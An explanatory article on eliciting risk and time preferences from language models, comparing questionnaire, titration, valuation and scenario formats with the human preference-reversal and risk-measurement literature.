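# Consistency of Risk and Time Preferences Elicited from Language Models

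## What risk and time preferences are, and how they are measured in a language model

Time preference is the degree to which someone values an outcome less because it comes later. Risk preference is the degree to which someone will accept a smaller expected gain in exchange for more certainty. Economists and psychologists have long measured both in people, usually by offering choices between sums of money. Researchers now give the same choices to large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do so partly because people ask these models about saving and investing, and some let them allocate money, so any built-in preference for earlier or safer options affects users who did not request it.

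Two ways of measuring the same preference in a model can give different results. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between less money today and more money later. The answers fitted a discount rate (the speed at which an outcome loses value with delay) of 0.0025 per day. They then searched, for each of the 27 items, for the delayed amount at which the model's answer switched. The median rate from these searches was 0.018 per day, about seven times higher. $100 due in 30 days is worth about $93 today at the first rate and about $65 at the second. The human comparison group's rate was 0.013, so the model looks more patient than people when measured by the questionnaire and less patient when measured by the searches.

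Neither figure is obviously the model's time preference, and the model may not have one. Researchers test whether it does by checking for consistency. They change the format of the question while keeping the trade-off fixed, as in this case. They also change what is at stake, from money to health, human lives, computing power or the model's own continuation. Finally, they compare the preferences a model states with the decisions it makes.

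### Discounting

The textbook model is exponential discounting, V = A·exp(−rD), where V is the present value of an amount A after a delay D, and r is the discount rate. Each extra day removes the same fraction of the value. The main alternative is hyperbolic discounting, V = A/(1 + kD), in which value drops quickly at first and slowly afterwards. A higher k means less patience. Throughout, k is per day unless another unit is given.

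The two formulas can predict different choices when both options are delayed by the same amount. A hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.01 who is offered $55 now or $75 in 61 days values the $75 at 75/1.61, or about $47, and takes the $55. If both options are delayed by a year, the $55 is worth 55/4.65 = $11.83 and the $75 is worth 75/5.26 = $14.26, so the chooser prefers to wait for the $75. An exponential chooser would never switch, because the extra year multiplies both values by the same factor. Researchers usually model people as hyperbolic, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same curve fits language models.

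Their 27 items come from the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. One item offers $54 now or $55 in 117 days. A person is indifferent when 54 = 55/(1 + 117k), which gives

k = (55/54 − 1)/117 ≈ 0.00016 per day.

Anyone with a lower k waits, and anyone with a higher k takes the $54. At the high end of the range, the choice between $11 today and $30 in 7 days corresponds to k ≈ 0.25. *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition*, a study of patients after anaesthesia, uses a nine-item version that covers the same range. The full version has nine groups of three items, and the items in a group share a k but differ in amounts and delays. For example, *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* lists $19 now or $25 in 53 days and $40 now or $55 in 62 days, which both have a k of about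 0.006.

To score the questionnaire, the researcher tries candidate rates between the groups and keeps the one that predicts the most answers. The share of answers it predicts is the consistency score. For Qwen3-4B, the best rate predicted 89% of answers (24 of 27), against 96% for the human controls. Despite this score, no single rate describes the model's behaviour. A true hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.0025 would have switched at that rate in all 27 searches, but the model's switching points implied rates as high as 0.657.

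Fitting the formula always produces a value for k, even when the choices follow no sensible pattern, so the pattern needs checking first. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) plotted the fitted probability of waiting against the delay and the size of the premium. This probability should rise with the premium and fall with the delay. For most of the models it did not behave this way, so k means very little for them.

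### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser judges to be as good as the gamble, and for a risk-averse chooser it is below $50. How far below depends on the curvature of the utility function. A common choice is constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The risk parameter γ is zero for someone who cares only about expected value, positive for someone risk-averse, and negative for someone risk-seeking. At γ = 1 the formula is undefined, and the logarithm replaces it. With γ = 0.5, utility is 2√x. A 50% chance of $100 then has expected utility 0.5 × 2√100 = 10, and a sure $25 has the same utility, since 2√25 = 10. This person would give up half of the gamble's $50 expected value to avoid the risk. "Relative" means that this fraction stays the same as the stakes grow,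 so a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth $250 to the same person.

Risk parameters from different utility models are not comparable. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered models pairs of investment portfolios and fitted V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return in percent and σ its standard deviation. Under this formula, a portfolio with a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation is as good as one with a 12% expected return and a 20% standard deviation when β = 7/419, or about 0.017. All twelve models had a positive β, which makes them risk-averse, but each β was below 0.012, so the formula predicts that all of them would choose the riskier portfolio here. A risk-averse model needs a higher expected return to accept more risk, but it does not always choose the safer option.

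Risk and time preferences are also hard to measure separately. Someone who doubts that the later payment will arrive looks impatient, even if the delay itself does not bother them.

### The question formats

The simplest way to measure a risk or time preference is to offer a choice between two options, but a single choice only puts a bound on the preference. Titration varies one option until the answer switches, which locates the point of indifference. *An exploration of relationships between associative and non-associative measures of inhibition* shows the usual procedure with people. The later reward is fixed at £1,000, while the immediate reward rises from £5 in one block and falls from £1,000 in another. The researchers average the two switching points at each of five delays and fit a hyperbola to the averages.

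Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead kept the immediate amount fixed and varied the delayed one, up to 20 times the immediate amount. They used binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, for up to 20 steps. When they asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. That implies a k above 2.7, more than ten times the steepest item on the questionnaire. Such items have no switching point within this range and are left out of the median, which can therefore understate impatience. Binary search also assumes only one switching point. If the answers switch back and forth, it returns whichever switching point it lands on.

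In **direct valuation**, the respondent states a number that makes two options equally attractive, such as a certainty equivalent or a selling price. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) lists several variants, such as asking what probability of winning $20 would be as good as a 60% chance of winning $30. The paper also counts price lists as valuations, because a list of choices with one changing amount yields a single indifference value. Titration therefore falls somewhere between choosing and pricing, and whether a study "compares choices with valuations" depends partly on which of the two titration is counted as.

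**Rating-scale questionnaires** ask respondents to describe themselves. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, lists 30 risky activities in ethics, health and safety, recreation, social life, gambling and investment. It asks how likely the respondent would be to do each, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) gave DOSPERT to models one item at a time. They also used the 44-item Big Five Inventory, a general personality questionnaire that never mentions risk. The inventory words some items in reverse, so a habit of agreeing with everything largely cancels out. DOSPERT has no reversed items, so a model that favours high numbers will look like a risk-taker.

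**Sequential risk tasks.** In the Columbia Card Task, the player chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing how many are loss cards, how much each gain card pays and how much a loss card costs. Turning over a loss card ends the round, so the number of cards turned measures how much risk the player accepts. A player who turns 16 cards has a 50% chance of hitting a loss card if the deck contains one, and an 89% chance if it contains three. The player either turns cards one by one and sees each result (the "hot" version) or states a number in advance (the "cold" version).

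The Balloon Analogue Risk Task replaces known odds with unknown ones. Each pump of a virtual balloon adds a little money to a temporary bank, and the player can stop and collect at any time. The player does not know when the balloon will burst, and loses the money for that balloon if it bursts before they collect. The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

Kocielnik and colleagues used the cold card task and a version of the balloon task in which the model states its number of pumps in advance. This suits a system that answers in text, but it removes the sequence of decisions, so the model cannot react to a run of good luck or learn from a burst balloon. The model instead chooses a single number under risk, which is closer to a valuation than the name of the task suggests.

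**Decisions in scenarios.** The last format places the trade-off inside a described situation. In one scenario from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, a household head, an individual or a committee chooses between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses such scenarios to separate stated preferences, meaning a model's reported agreement with general principles, from revealed preferences, which the researcher infers from its decisions in context. In a stricter usage, "revealed" applies only to decisions that take effect. Most decisions in this literature are hypothetical, and "revealed preference" may just mean an answer to a multiple-choice question.

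### What is peculiar to models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score u for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule:

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ)

The temperature τ sets how random the output is. Suppose "A" and "B" are the only possible answers and "A" scores one point higher. The model answers A 73% of the time at τ = 1, 88% of the time at τ = 0.5, and always as τ approaches zero, although the scores are the same in all three cases. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule for turning scores into choices is identical to the random utility model that economists use for human choices, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock. The gap between two scores can then represent strength of preference.

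In open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can read the scores directly. For most closed models, they have to repeat the question and count how often the model gives each answer. Buchanan and Foster asked closed models each estimation question 20 times. If the true probability is 50%, a share based on 20 answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Researchers who read the scores directly have to decide how to treat any probability on tokens other than A and B, which was about a quarter of the total for Llama 3.1 70B.

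Rios-Sialer and colleagues always took the top-scoring token, so their switching points are exactly repeatable. But this method doesn't show whether a choice that changes when one dollar is added reflects a firm threshold or a near-tie.

**Order and labels.** An option's position on the page can decide the answer. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open models each pair of portfolios twice, with the labels swapped, and counted how often the model picked the same slot both times. This happened in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, in 14% of those where return had to be weighed against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good. Position therefore matters only when the options are close. This is a problem when searching for a switching point, because the search concentrates on options that are close.

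Order effects can also make a model's preference look moderate. In tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, on the investment choice without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the ten-year option 100% of the time when it came second and 23% of the time when it came first. The overall rate was 62%, which on its own looks like a mild preference for waiting. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and average the score gaps, which removes the order effect if it is the same size in both.

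Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that conversational models were sensitive to the order of the options and to gain or loss framing, while reasoning models were insensitive to both. Their comparison suggests that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor. Asking an ordinary model to think aloud does not replace this training. When Buchanan and Foster tried it on four small models, the estimated position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one.

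A model in a new conversation cannot see its earlier answers, so a researcher who asks each question in a separate session compares two distributions of answers. Some answers will then conflict by chance. If a model favours the safer of two gambles 70% of the time both when choosing and when pricing, independent pairs of answers will still conflict 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore also reports the smallest disagreement that the two distributions allow, which is zero in this example. Asking both questions in one session does not solve the problem because the first answer may prime the second, as Kocielnik and colleagues point out.

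**Recognising the test.** The standard tests are well known, so models may have seen them in training. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model completed a list of choices between 20 cents in four weeks and an earlier payment that shrank with each choice. Asked how it knew its answers, the model replied that it had no preferences of its own, that it recognised a classic test of discounting, and that it had estimated where a typical person would switch. This explanation is a self-report and may not describe how the model produced its answers. If it is right, the measured discount rate k reflects the model's estimate of how people choose rather than a preference of its own.

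Prompts often leave open whose preference they measure. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that it was a 35-year-old with a stable job. Buchanan and Foster wrote of "your annual financial portfolio". *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) has a user describe an offer of money now or later and ask which to take. These prompts could measure, respectively, how the model plays a role, its default preference, and its view of what is good for someone else, and a model might reasonably answer them differently.

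### What ought to stay the same

The format test checks for what economists call procedure invariance, which means that two formats measuring the same preference should rank the options the same way, because the amounts, odds and dates are the same in both. For example, anyone who prefers a sure $14 to a 50% chance of $30 should price that chance below $14. Choosing one gamble but putting a higher price on the other is called a preference reversal.

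O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a stable preference can produce different percentages in two formats, since one format may be noisier than the other. Their basic condition for an individual is only that the probability of favouring the safer option be above one half in both formats or below one half in both. A model that chooses the safer gamble 60% of the time and prices it higher 90% of the time meets this condition, but a model that prices it higher only 40% of the time does not, given enough samples to be sure of the figures. In human experiments that pool many people, even the second pattern can arise from stable preferences. A single model that answers many times is closer to one person measured repeatedly, so the individual condition is the natural one to use.

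Domain generality means that the same parameter, or the same ordering of models, holds for different kinds of outcome. The logic of choice does not require this. Money received early can earn interest, unlike a life saved early, so a model could have good reasons to discount the two differently. A difference between domains shows that the parameter is specific to its domain, not that the model is confused. Comparisons of a model's questionnaire answers with its decisions often change both format and subject. For example, a questionnaire about skydiving differs from a card game in both.

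There are also two standards of agreement. The first requires matching levels, meaning that a model has the same k or β in both tests. The second requires only rank-order stability, meaning that models keep their order from most to least cautious. Studies of people often use only a standard similar to the second. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), for instance, compares two measures of patience by their correlation, which does not show whether they imply the same rate.

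Models can fail in both ways. Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio questions with more compact wording but kept the design of the choices the same. The table gives β for the seven open models, with each model's rank from most to least risk-averse in brackets.

| Model | Standard wording | Compact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 (1) | 0.0043 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 (2) | 0.0002 (7) |
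| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 (3) | 0.0065 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 (4) | 0.0050 (2) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 (5) | 0.0044 (3) |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 (6) | 0.0039 (5) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 (7) | 0.0033 (6) |

Llama 3.1 8B went from second most risk-averse to least, and the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.14. The models other than Llama and Ministral kept the same order. Under the standard wording, the scores of those two models responded least to expected return. Because β is a ratio with that response in the denominator, their estimates were already the most fragile.

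Which standard matters depends on the use. Predicting what a model will do with a particular portfolio requires the level. If someone wants the most cautious of several models for a medical task and only has financial test results, they could accept levels that shift between domains as long as the models stay in the same order.

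## How stable these measurements are in people

People are the natural comparison for a model's consistency, and their answers also depend on how they are asked. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a person's apparent willingness to take risks varies with whether a researcher asks for a choice, a price or a self-description.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. The "P bet" in each pair offered a high probability of a modest win, and the "$ bet" offered a lower probability of a large win. In one pair, the P bet was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (expected value $3.95), and the $ bet was a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (expected value $3.94).

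In the first experiment, 173 students picked a bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The stakes were imaginary. Of these students, 127 reversed their preference every time they had chosen the P bet, later putting a higher price on the $ bet.

The second experiment used 49 new pairs and asked 66 students for the most they would pay to play each bet. In the third, designed to rule out carelessness, 14 students played for real money and made every choice and set every price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. A roulette wheel generated a counteroffer for each bet. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet for that amount. Otherwise, the student played it. Students had nothing to gain from exaggerating their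 prices, because the price affected only whether the bet was sold, not how much they received for it.

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a later run of the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 players completed 53 games with their own money. Most played for 5 cents a chip, and the largest loss was $82.75. Half the bets were unfavourable versions of the others, with wins and losses swapped.

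| Experiment | Chose P bet | Priced P bet higher | Of P choosers, priced $ bet higher | Of $ choosers, priced P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: selling prices, imaginary | 51% | 12% | 83% | 6% |
| 2: buying prices, imaginary | 53% | 39% | 51% | 27% |
| 3: selling prices, real | 57% | 30% | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | 47% | 14% | 81% | 10% |
| Casino, unfavourable bets | 68% | 79% | 19% | 76% |

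Real stakes did not remove the reversals. The casino figures exclude pairs in which a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one. These made up about a third of the unfavourable pairs, so the last row is less reliable than the one above it.

Someone who reverses can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a person prices the $ bet at $7 and the P bet at $4 but would rather play the P bet. The experimenter sells them the $ bet for $7, swaps it for the P bet, buys the P bet back for $4, and is $3 ahead. After the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to make their answers consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this money pump. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

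### Why prices favour the large prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. In the example above, the price of the P bet needs to drop only 5 cents, from $4 to $3.95, while the price of the $ bet needs to drop about $12, from $16 to $3.94. Someone who makes three quarters of each adjustment prices the P bet at $3.96 and the $ bet at about $6.95. Choosing between the bets involves no such starting point, because people can compare them attribute by attribute.

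Psychologists call the general principle scale compatibility, meaning that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. When people price a gamble, both their answer and the payoff are in dollars, so they give the payoff more weight relative to the probability than they do when choosing between gambles.

The unfavourable casino bets tested this idea. If players start from the amount they could lose and adjust too little, they should underprice the $ bet, which carries the larger loss, and reversals should run the other way. The reversals did run the other way, which also counts against the simpler explanation that players named high prices because they wanted to keep playing. That motive would have raised the prices of unfavourable $ bets too.

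The second experiment provides more direct evidence, because people's choices and prices were related to different parts of the bets. Across 49 pairs of bets, the difference between the two possible losses correlated 0.82 with the number of people choosing the P bet, but did not affect the prices of the two bets differently. The ratio between the two possible wins correlated 0.55 with the number pricing the $ bet higher, and −0.03 with choices.

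A reversal could also come from circular choices, where someone prefers the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to some sum of cash, and that cash to the P bet. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested for this in 1990 by adding choices between each bet and a fixed sum. Circular choices accounted for only about a tenth of the reversals, and overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for about two thirds. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* allows for people who choose differently on different occasions and also concludes that circular choice is not the main cause. It finds considerable regularity within choices and within valuations, but the two tasks appear to involve very different thought processes.

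### Whether noise is enough

Another possibility is that people have one stable preference and report it with errors. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered this in 1971. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P bet, and suppose that people misreport their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Call the share of responses that favour the P bet in both tasks a, and the share that favour the $ bet in both d. Let b be the share that choose P but price $ higher, and c the share that do the opposite. Then

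p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

For the first experiment, the right-hand side is about 0.29. Since p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, no value of p fits, whatever the error rates. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

This test assumes that everyone makes errors at the same rate, whichever bet they prefer. Without that assumption, stable preferences can produce figures close to those observed. Suppose 5% of people always favour the P bet. The other 95% truly prefer the $ bet but choose by tossing a coin, and they price the P bet higher by mistake 7% of the time. Then 84% of those who choose the P bet will price the $ bet higher (the experiment found 83%), and 7% of those who choose the $ bet will price the P bet higher (the experiment found 6%).

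O'Donoghue and colleagues generalize this argument by showing which combinations of choice and valuation percentages a population with stable preferences could produce. They check 323 earlier experiments against this result. People looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing in 72% of them. If errors are symmetric around each person's true value and unrelated to it, and preferences are symmetric across the population, only 20% of the experiments differ significantly from what stable preferences allow. If the only assumption is that errors are symmetric, 3% do. Both casino rows in the table pass even the stricter check, because choices and prices fall on the same side of 50%.

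So the percentages usually reported are not enough to distinguish noise from a real effect of format, but other evidence can help. People choosing at random should not have strong preferences, yet the students in the first experiment rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Their ratings were just as high for the choices they later reversed. Random errors also would not make choices follow the losses while prices follow the wins. Finally, errors that average out to zero cannot raise an average price, yet selling prices for $ bets averaged $3.56 above expected value in the first experiment, while buying prices in the second averaged 4 cents below it. The two experiments used different bets, which may explain part of that gap.

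O'Donoghue and colleagues could test stability more sharply because they had both choices and valuations from the same people in 424 experiments. They sorted the experiments into 84 groups that each shared a valuation task. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of the groups. Choices implied more caution than valuations when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and less when the gamble had three outcomes. The valuations were visibly skewed, though, and normal distributions are symmetric, so some of these rejections may reflect the assumption rather than unstable preferences.

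The evidence suggests that noise is part of the reason people's choices between gambles don't always match the prices they put on them. It also suggests that asking people to choose rather than price has a real effect, whose direction depends on the gambles. Asking the same questions repeatedly would better separate this effect from noise, but people get tired and remember their answers. Language models in separate sessions do neither, and researchers have since found that some models choose the safer gamble but price the riskier one higher.

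Even choices alone may not fit a single risk parameter. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe the classic example, published by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Under expected utility, this means

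0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0).

Most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, which requires the reverse inequality. No utility function satisfies both inequalities, so a risk parameter fitted to the first choice will mispredict the second.

### Several risk measures given to the same people

Reversals concern two formats and closely matched bets. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) examined more broadly whether people who look cautious on one measure of risk-taking also look cautious on others. They tested 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 for a day in Basel or Berlin. The 39 measures were 22 questionnaire scales, nine scores from behavioural tasks, and eight reports of habits such as smoking, drinking and gambling. The tasks included lotteries, a price list, the Balloon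 Analogue Risk Task and the Columbia Card Task.

| Comparison | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Between questionnaires | 0.20 |
| Between reports of habits | 0.18 |
| Between questionnaires and reports of habits | 0.13 |
| Between tasks | 0.08 |
| Between questionnaires and tasks | 0.06 |
| Between tasks and reports of habits | 0.03 |

Researchers led from the University of Basel ranked participants from most to least risk-taking on each task. Each person's average rank across tasks was close to what random ranking would produce. The same group wrote a second paper on the tasks alone, and economists now call this inconsistency across tasks the "risk elicitation puzzle".

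Unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly with anything, and the tasks were less reliable than the questionnaires. In 109 people who repeated the tests six months later, scores on the two occasions correlated 0.46 on average for tasks and 0.68 for questionnaires. Dividing the mean correlations by these reliabilities gives rough estimates for error-free measures of about 0.29 between questionnaires, 0.17 between tasks, and 0.11 between questionnaires and tasks. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures for unreliability, and the gap between tasks and the other measures remained.

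They also fitted a statistical model with one general risk factor and seven narrower ones. Together these explained 31% of the variation in all the measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. The general factor was very stable over six months, with a correlation of 0.85, but it explained little or none of the variation in the tasks. Only one narrower factor linked several tasks, all of them choices between lotteries. University of Lausanne's *Risk Preference*, the abstract of a talk reviewing meta-analyses and large surveys, similarly concludes that self-reports reveal a moderately stable general trait and that tasks are of surprisingly limited use for finding one.

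Questionnaires agree with one another better than tasks do, but this does not prove that they are more accurate, because a person with a mistaken self-image can repeat the mistake on every form. Reports of habits offer some support for the questionnaires, since they cover specific behaviour and agree better with questionnaires than with tasks, but they are self-reports too. The tasks may also measure different things from one another. The balloon task involves learning about unknown odds and a price list does not, so a person could have good reasons to act differently in each. Small payoffs might also have weakened the tasks as measures, though seven of the eight paid real money and the questionnaires agreed better without any incentives.

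Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz also doubted that people have a single risk preference, so in 2002 they published the DOSPERT questionnaire, which measures risk-taking separately in different areas of life. They found that people were not consistently cautious or bold across these areas, and that much of the variation was related to how risky and how rewarding people thought each activity was. A climber may see less danger in climbing than other people do, without liking danger any more than they do.

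The results from Basel and Berlin show a general factor, but separate factors for health, finance, recreation, driving and work remain after accounting for it. A person's total questionnaire score therefore gives some information about their attitude to medical risk, for example, and their answers to the health items add more.

### Delayed money and delayed health

The stability of discount rates may also depend on the domain and the question format. In the 1990s, the psychologist Gretchen Chapman asked people to make trade-offs between present and future money, and between present and future health, such as a period of full health now against a longer one later. A person's answers within one domain agreed fairly well, but their discount rates for money and health correlated only weakly.

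The question format also affects measures of time preference. In matching, the time-preference version of direct valuation, a person states the delayed amount that would be as good as a given immediate one. David Hardisty and colleagues compared matching with choice titration in 2013. The matching answers fitted discounting formulas better, but the discount rates from choices better predicted behaviour such as smoking and paying off credit card debt.

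### What this leads one to expect of a model

If models resembled people, their rankings from most to least cautious would be only weakly similar across tasks, and somewhat more similar across questionnaires. Questionnaire scores would predict behaviour in the tasks poorly. Correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 would be normal. A model that chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher would be doing what most of the 173 students did.

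A correlation of 0.2 is clearly above zero in a sample of 1,507 people. With 12 models, the number in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study, the 95% interval around 0.2 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. A sample that small cannot show whether the correlation among models is as weak as it is among people, zero, or strong.

Some causes of inconsistency in people don't apply to models. People's circumstances can change in the six months between two tests, and their attention wanders. If a model always gives its top-scoring answer, any disagreement between two formats must come from the wording, the order of the options or the format itself rather than from random error.

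## Discount rates for money under different question formats

Qwen3-4B's discount rate was 0.0025 per day on the questionnaire, while its median rate in the searches was 0.018. Random error cannot explain this gap, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues always took the top-scoring answer. They also gave the questionnaire to three other models, and took the human figures from Kirby's 1999 study.

| Respondent | k per day | Answers the rate predicts |
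|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 96% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% |

The paper's main claim, that language models discount the future several times less steeply than people, is based on these figures. Three of the models have the same k, partly because the scale is coarse. The nine groups of items have k values of about 0.00016, 0.0004, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.006, 0.016, 0.04, 0.1 and 0.25. All choosers with rates between 0.001 and 0.0025 get the same score, because they take the immediate money in the three lowest groups and wait in the other six.

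### The search for a switching point

One item offers $19 now or $25 in 53 days. The search varies the later amount between $19 and a cap of $380 (20 times $19), starting near the middle at $200. A chooser with k = 0.018 waits for the $200, so the switching point must be lower. The search lowers the amount to $109, then $64, then $42, and the chooser waits each time. At $30 the chooser takes the $19, so the switching point lies between $30 and $42. A few more questions narrow it to $37, which gives k = (37/19 − 1)/53 ≈ 0.018.

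Because of the cap, the highest k the search can record is 19/D, which is 2.7 for the questionnaire's shortest delay (7 days) but only 0.10 for its longest (186 days). For a chooser with k = 0.2, the search would find a switching point on the short items but not on the long ones. The medians and means below cover only the items on which the search found a switch.

| Model and prompt | Items with a switch (of 27) | Median k | Mean k |
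|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answer only | 26 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | 10 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-4B as heroin patient, answer only | 24 | 0.033 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-4B as heroin patient, written reasoning | 3 | 0.117 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 8 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning | 12 | 0.046 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-8B as heroin patient, answer only | 9 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
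| Qwen3-8B as heroin patient, written reasoning | 13 | 0.012 | 0.051 |

In the top row, a few items with high discount rates raise the mean to four times the median. The highest switching point alone (k = 0.657) makes up a third of the total.

Which model is more patient also seems to depend on the format. Qwen3-8B has the lower rate on the questionnaire but the higher median in the search. That median comes from only eight items, and the 19 items without a switch could change it completely. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switch as extreme impatience, with the model refusing even 20 times the immediate amount. This can't be true of all 19. A k of 0.0016 predicts waiting on 18 of the original questionnaire's 27 items and matches 25 of the model's answers, so the model waited on at least 16 items and took the immediate money on at most 11. It had therefore already agreed to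 wait on at least eight of the 19 items without a switch.

On those items, Qwen3-8B may have kept choosing to wait however small the later amount became. The paper gives an example of this from a run in which Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin patient, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today. Depending on what happened on the remaining items, its median over all 27 could be zero or could exceed 0.057, so the search doesn't show which model is more patient.

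### Written reasoning and assigned roles

Asking Qwen3-4B to reason before answering reduced the number of items with a switch from 26 to 10. The model gave nearly the same reason each time, that money today provides "immediate access" and can meet immediate needs. It also cited possible inflation when it turned down $85 in a week for $31 now. The reported median of 0.037 covers only the ten items with a switch. If the model refused the maximum on the other 17, those ten were the items on which it was most flexible, and the median over all 27 would be higher than the search can record. In Qwen3-8B, written reasoning instead raised the number of items with a switch from 8 to 12.

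The written reasons do not always match the answers. In the role of a heroin patient, Qwen3-4B chose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. When the larger sum was $924, its written reasons favored the $47, and it chose the $47. At $925, it gave almost the same reasons but answered "later". That switch gives a discount rate of k = 0.117, which is the median of the only three switches the search found in that condition.

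Rios-Sialer and colleagues based the heroin patient role on the average patient in Kirby's study, who was 36, had used heroin for about eight years and was in outpatient treatment. The real patients' k was about twice that of the comparison group. On the questionnaire, the role raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, close to the human pattern. In the answer-only search, it raised the median k for Qwen3-4B but lowered it from 0.057 to 0.002 for Qwen3-8B. With written reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose the delayed reward on 22 of the 27 original items, on the grounds that delaying gratification would help its recovery. Someone using Qwen3-8B to simulate patients could therefore conclude that heroin users are either less or more patient than other people, depending on the format.

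### Larger sums, and deadlines

In a third format from the same paper, 30 models answered prompts that offered either $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. The researchers varied the order of the options, the labels (a/b or x/y), the framing of the scenario and the deadline, for a total of 960 prompts per model.

Without a deadline, this is an ordinary question about patience, and a known k predicts the answer. A hyperbolic chooser prefers $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months if k is below about 0.0015, and prefers $300,000 in ten years if k is below about 0.015. The chooser prefers $500,000 in ten years at any k, because it is 25 times $20,000, and hyperbolic discounting never discounts a ten-year delay more than 20 times as heavily as a six-month delay.

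Qwen3-4B's questionnaire rate of 0.0025 predicts that it will take the $20,000 over $100,000 in ten years, and its search median of 0.018 predicts that it will do so even over $300,000. But it chose the ten-year option 97% of the time at $100,000 and 100% of the time at $300,000, which makes it more patient than in either of the other formats. People tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and a similar effect might explain part of the difference, but the investment prompts also differ from the questionnaire in wording and role.

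Only some models responded to the size of the payout. GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year option 63% of the time at $100,000 and always at $300,000, which would put its discount rate k a little below 0.0015. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 81% to 100%. The Qwen models were already near 100% at the lowest amount, so the test gives no switching point for them.

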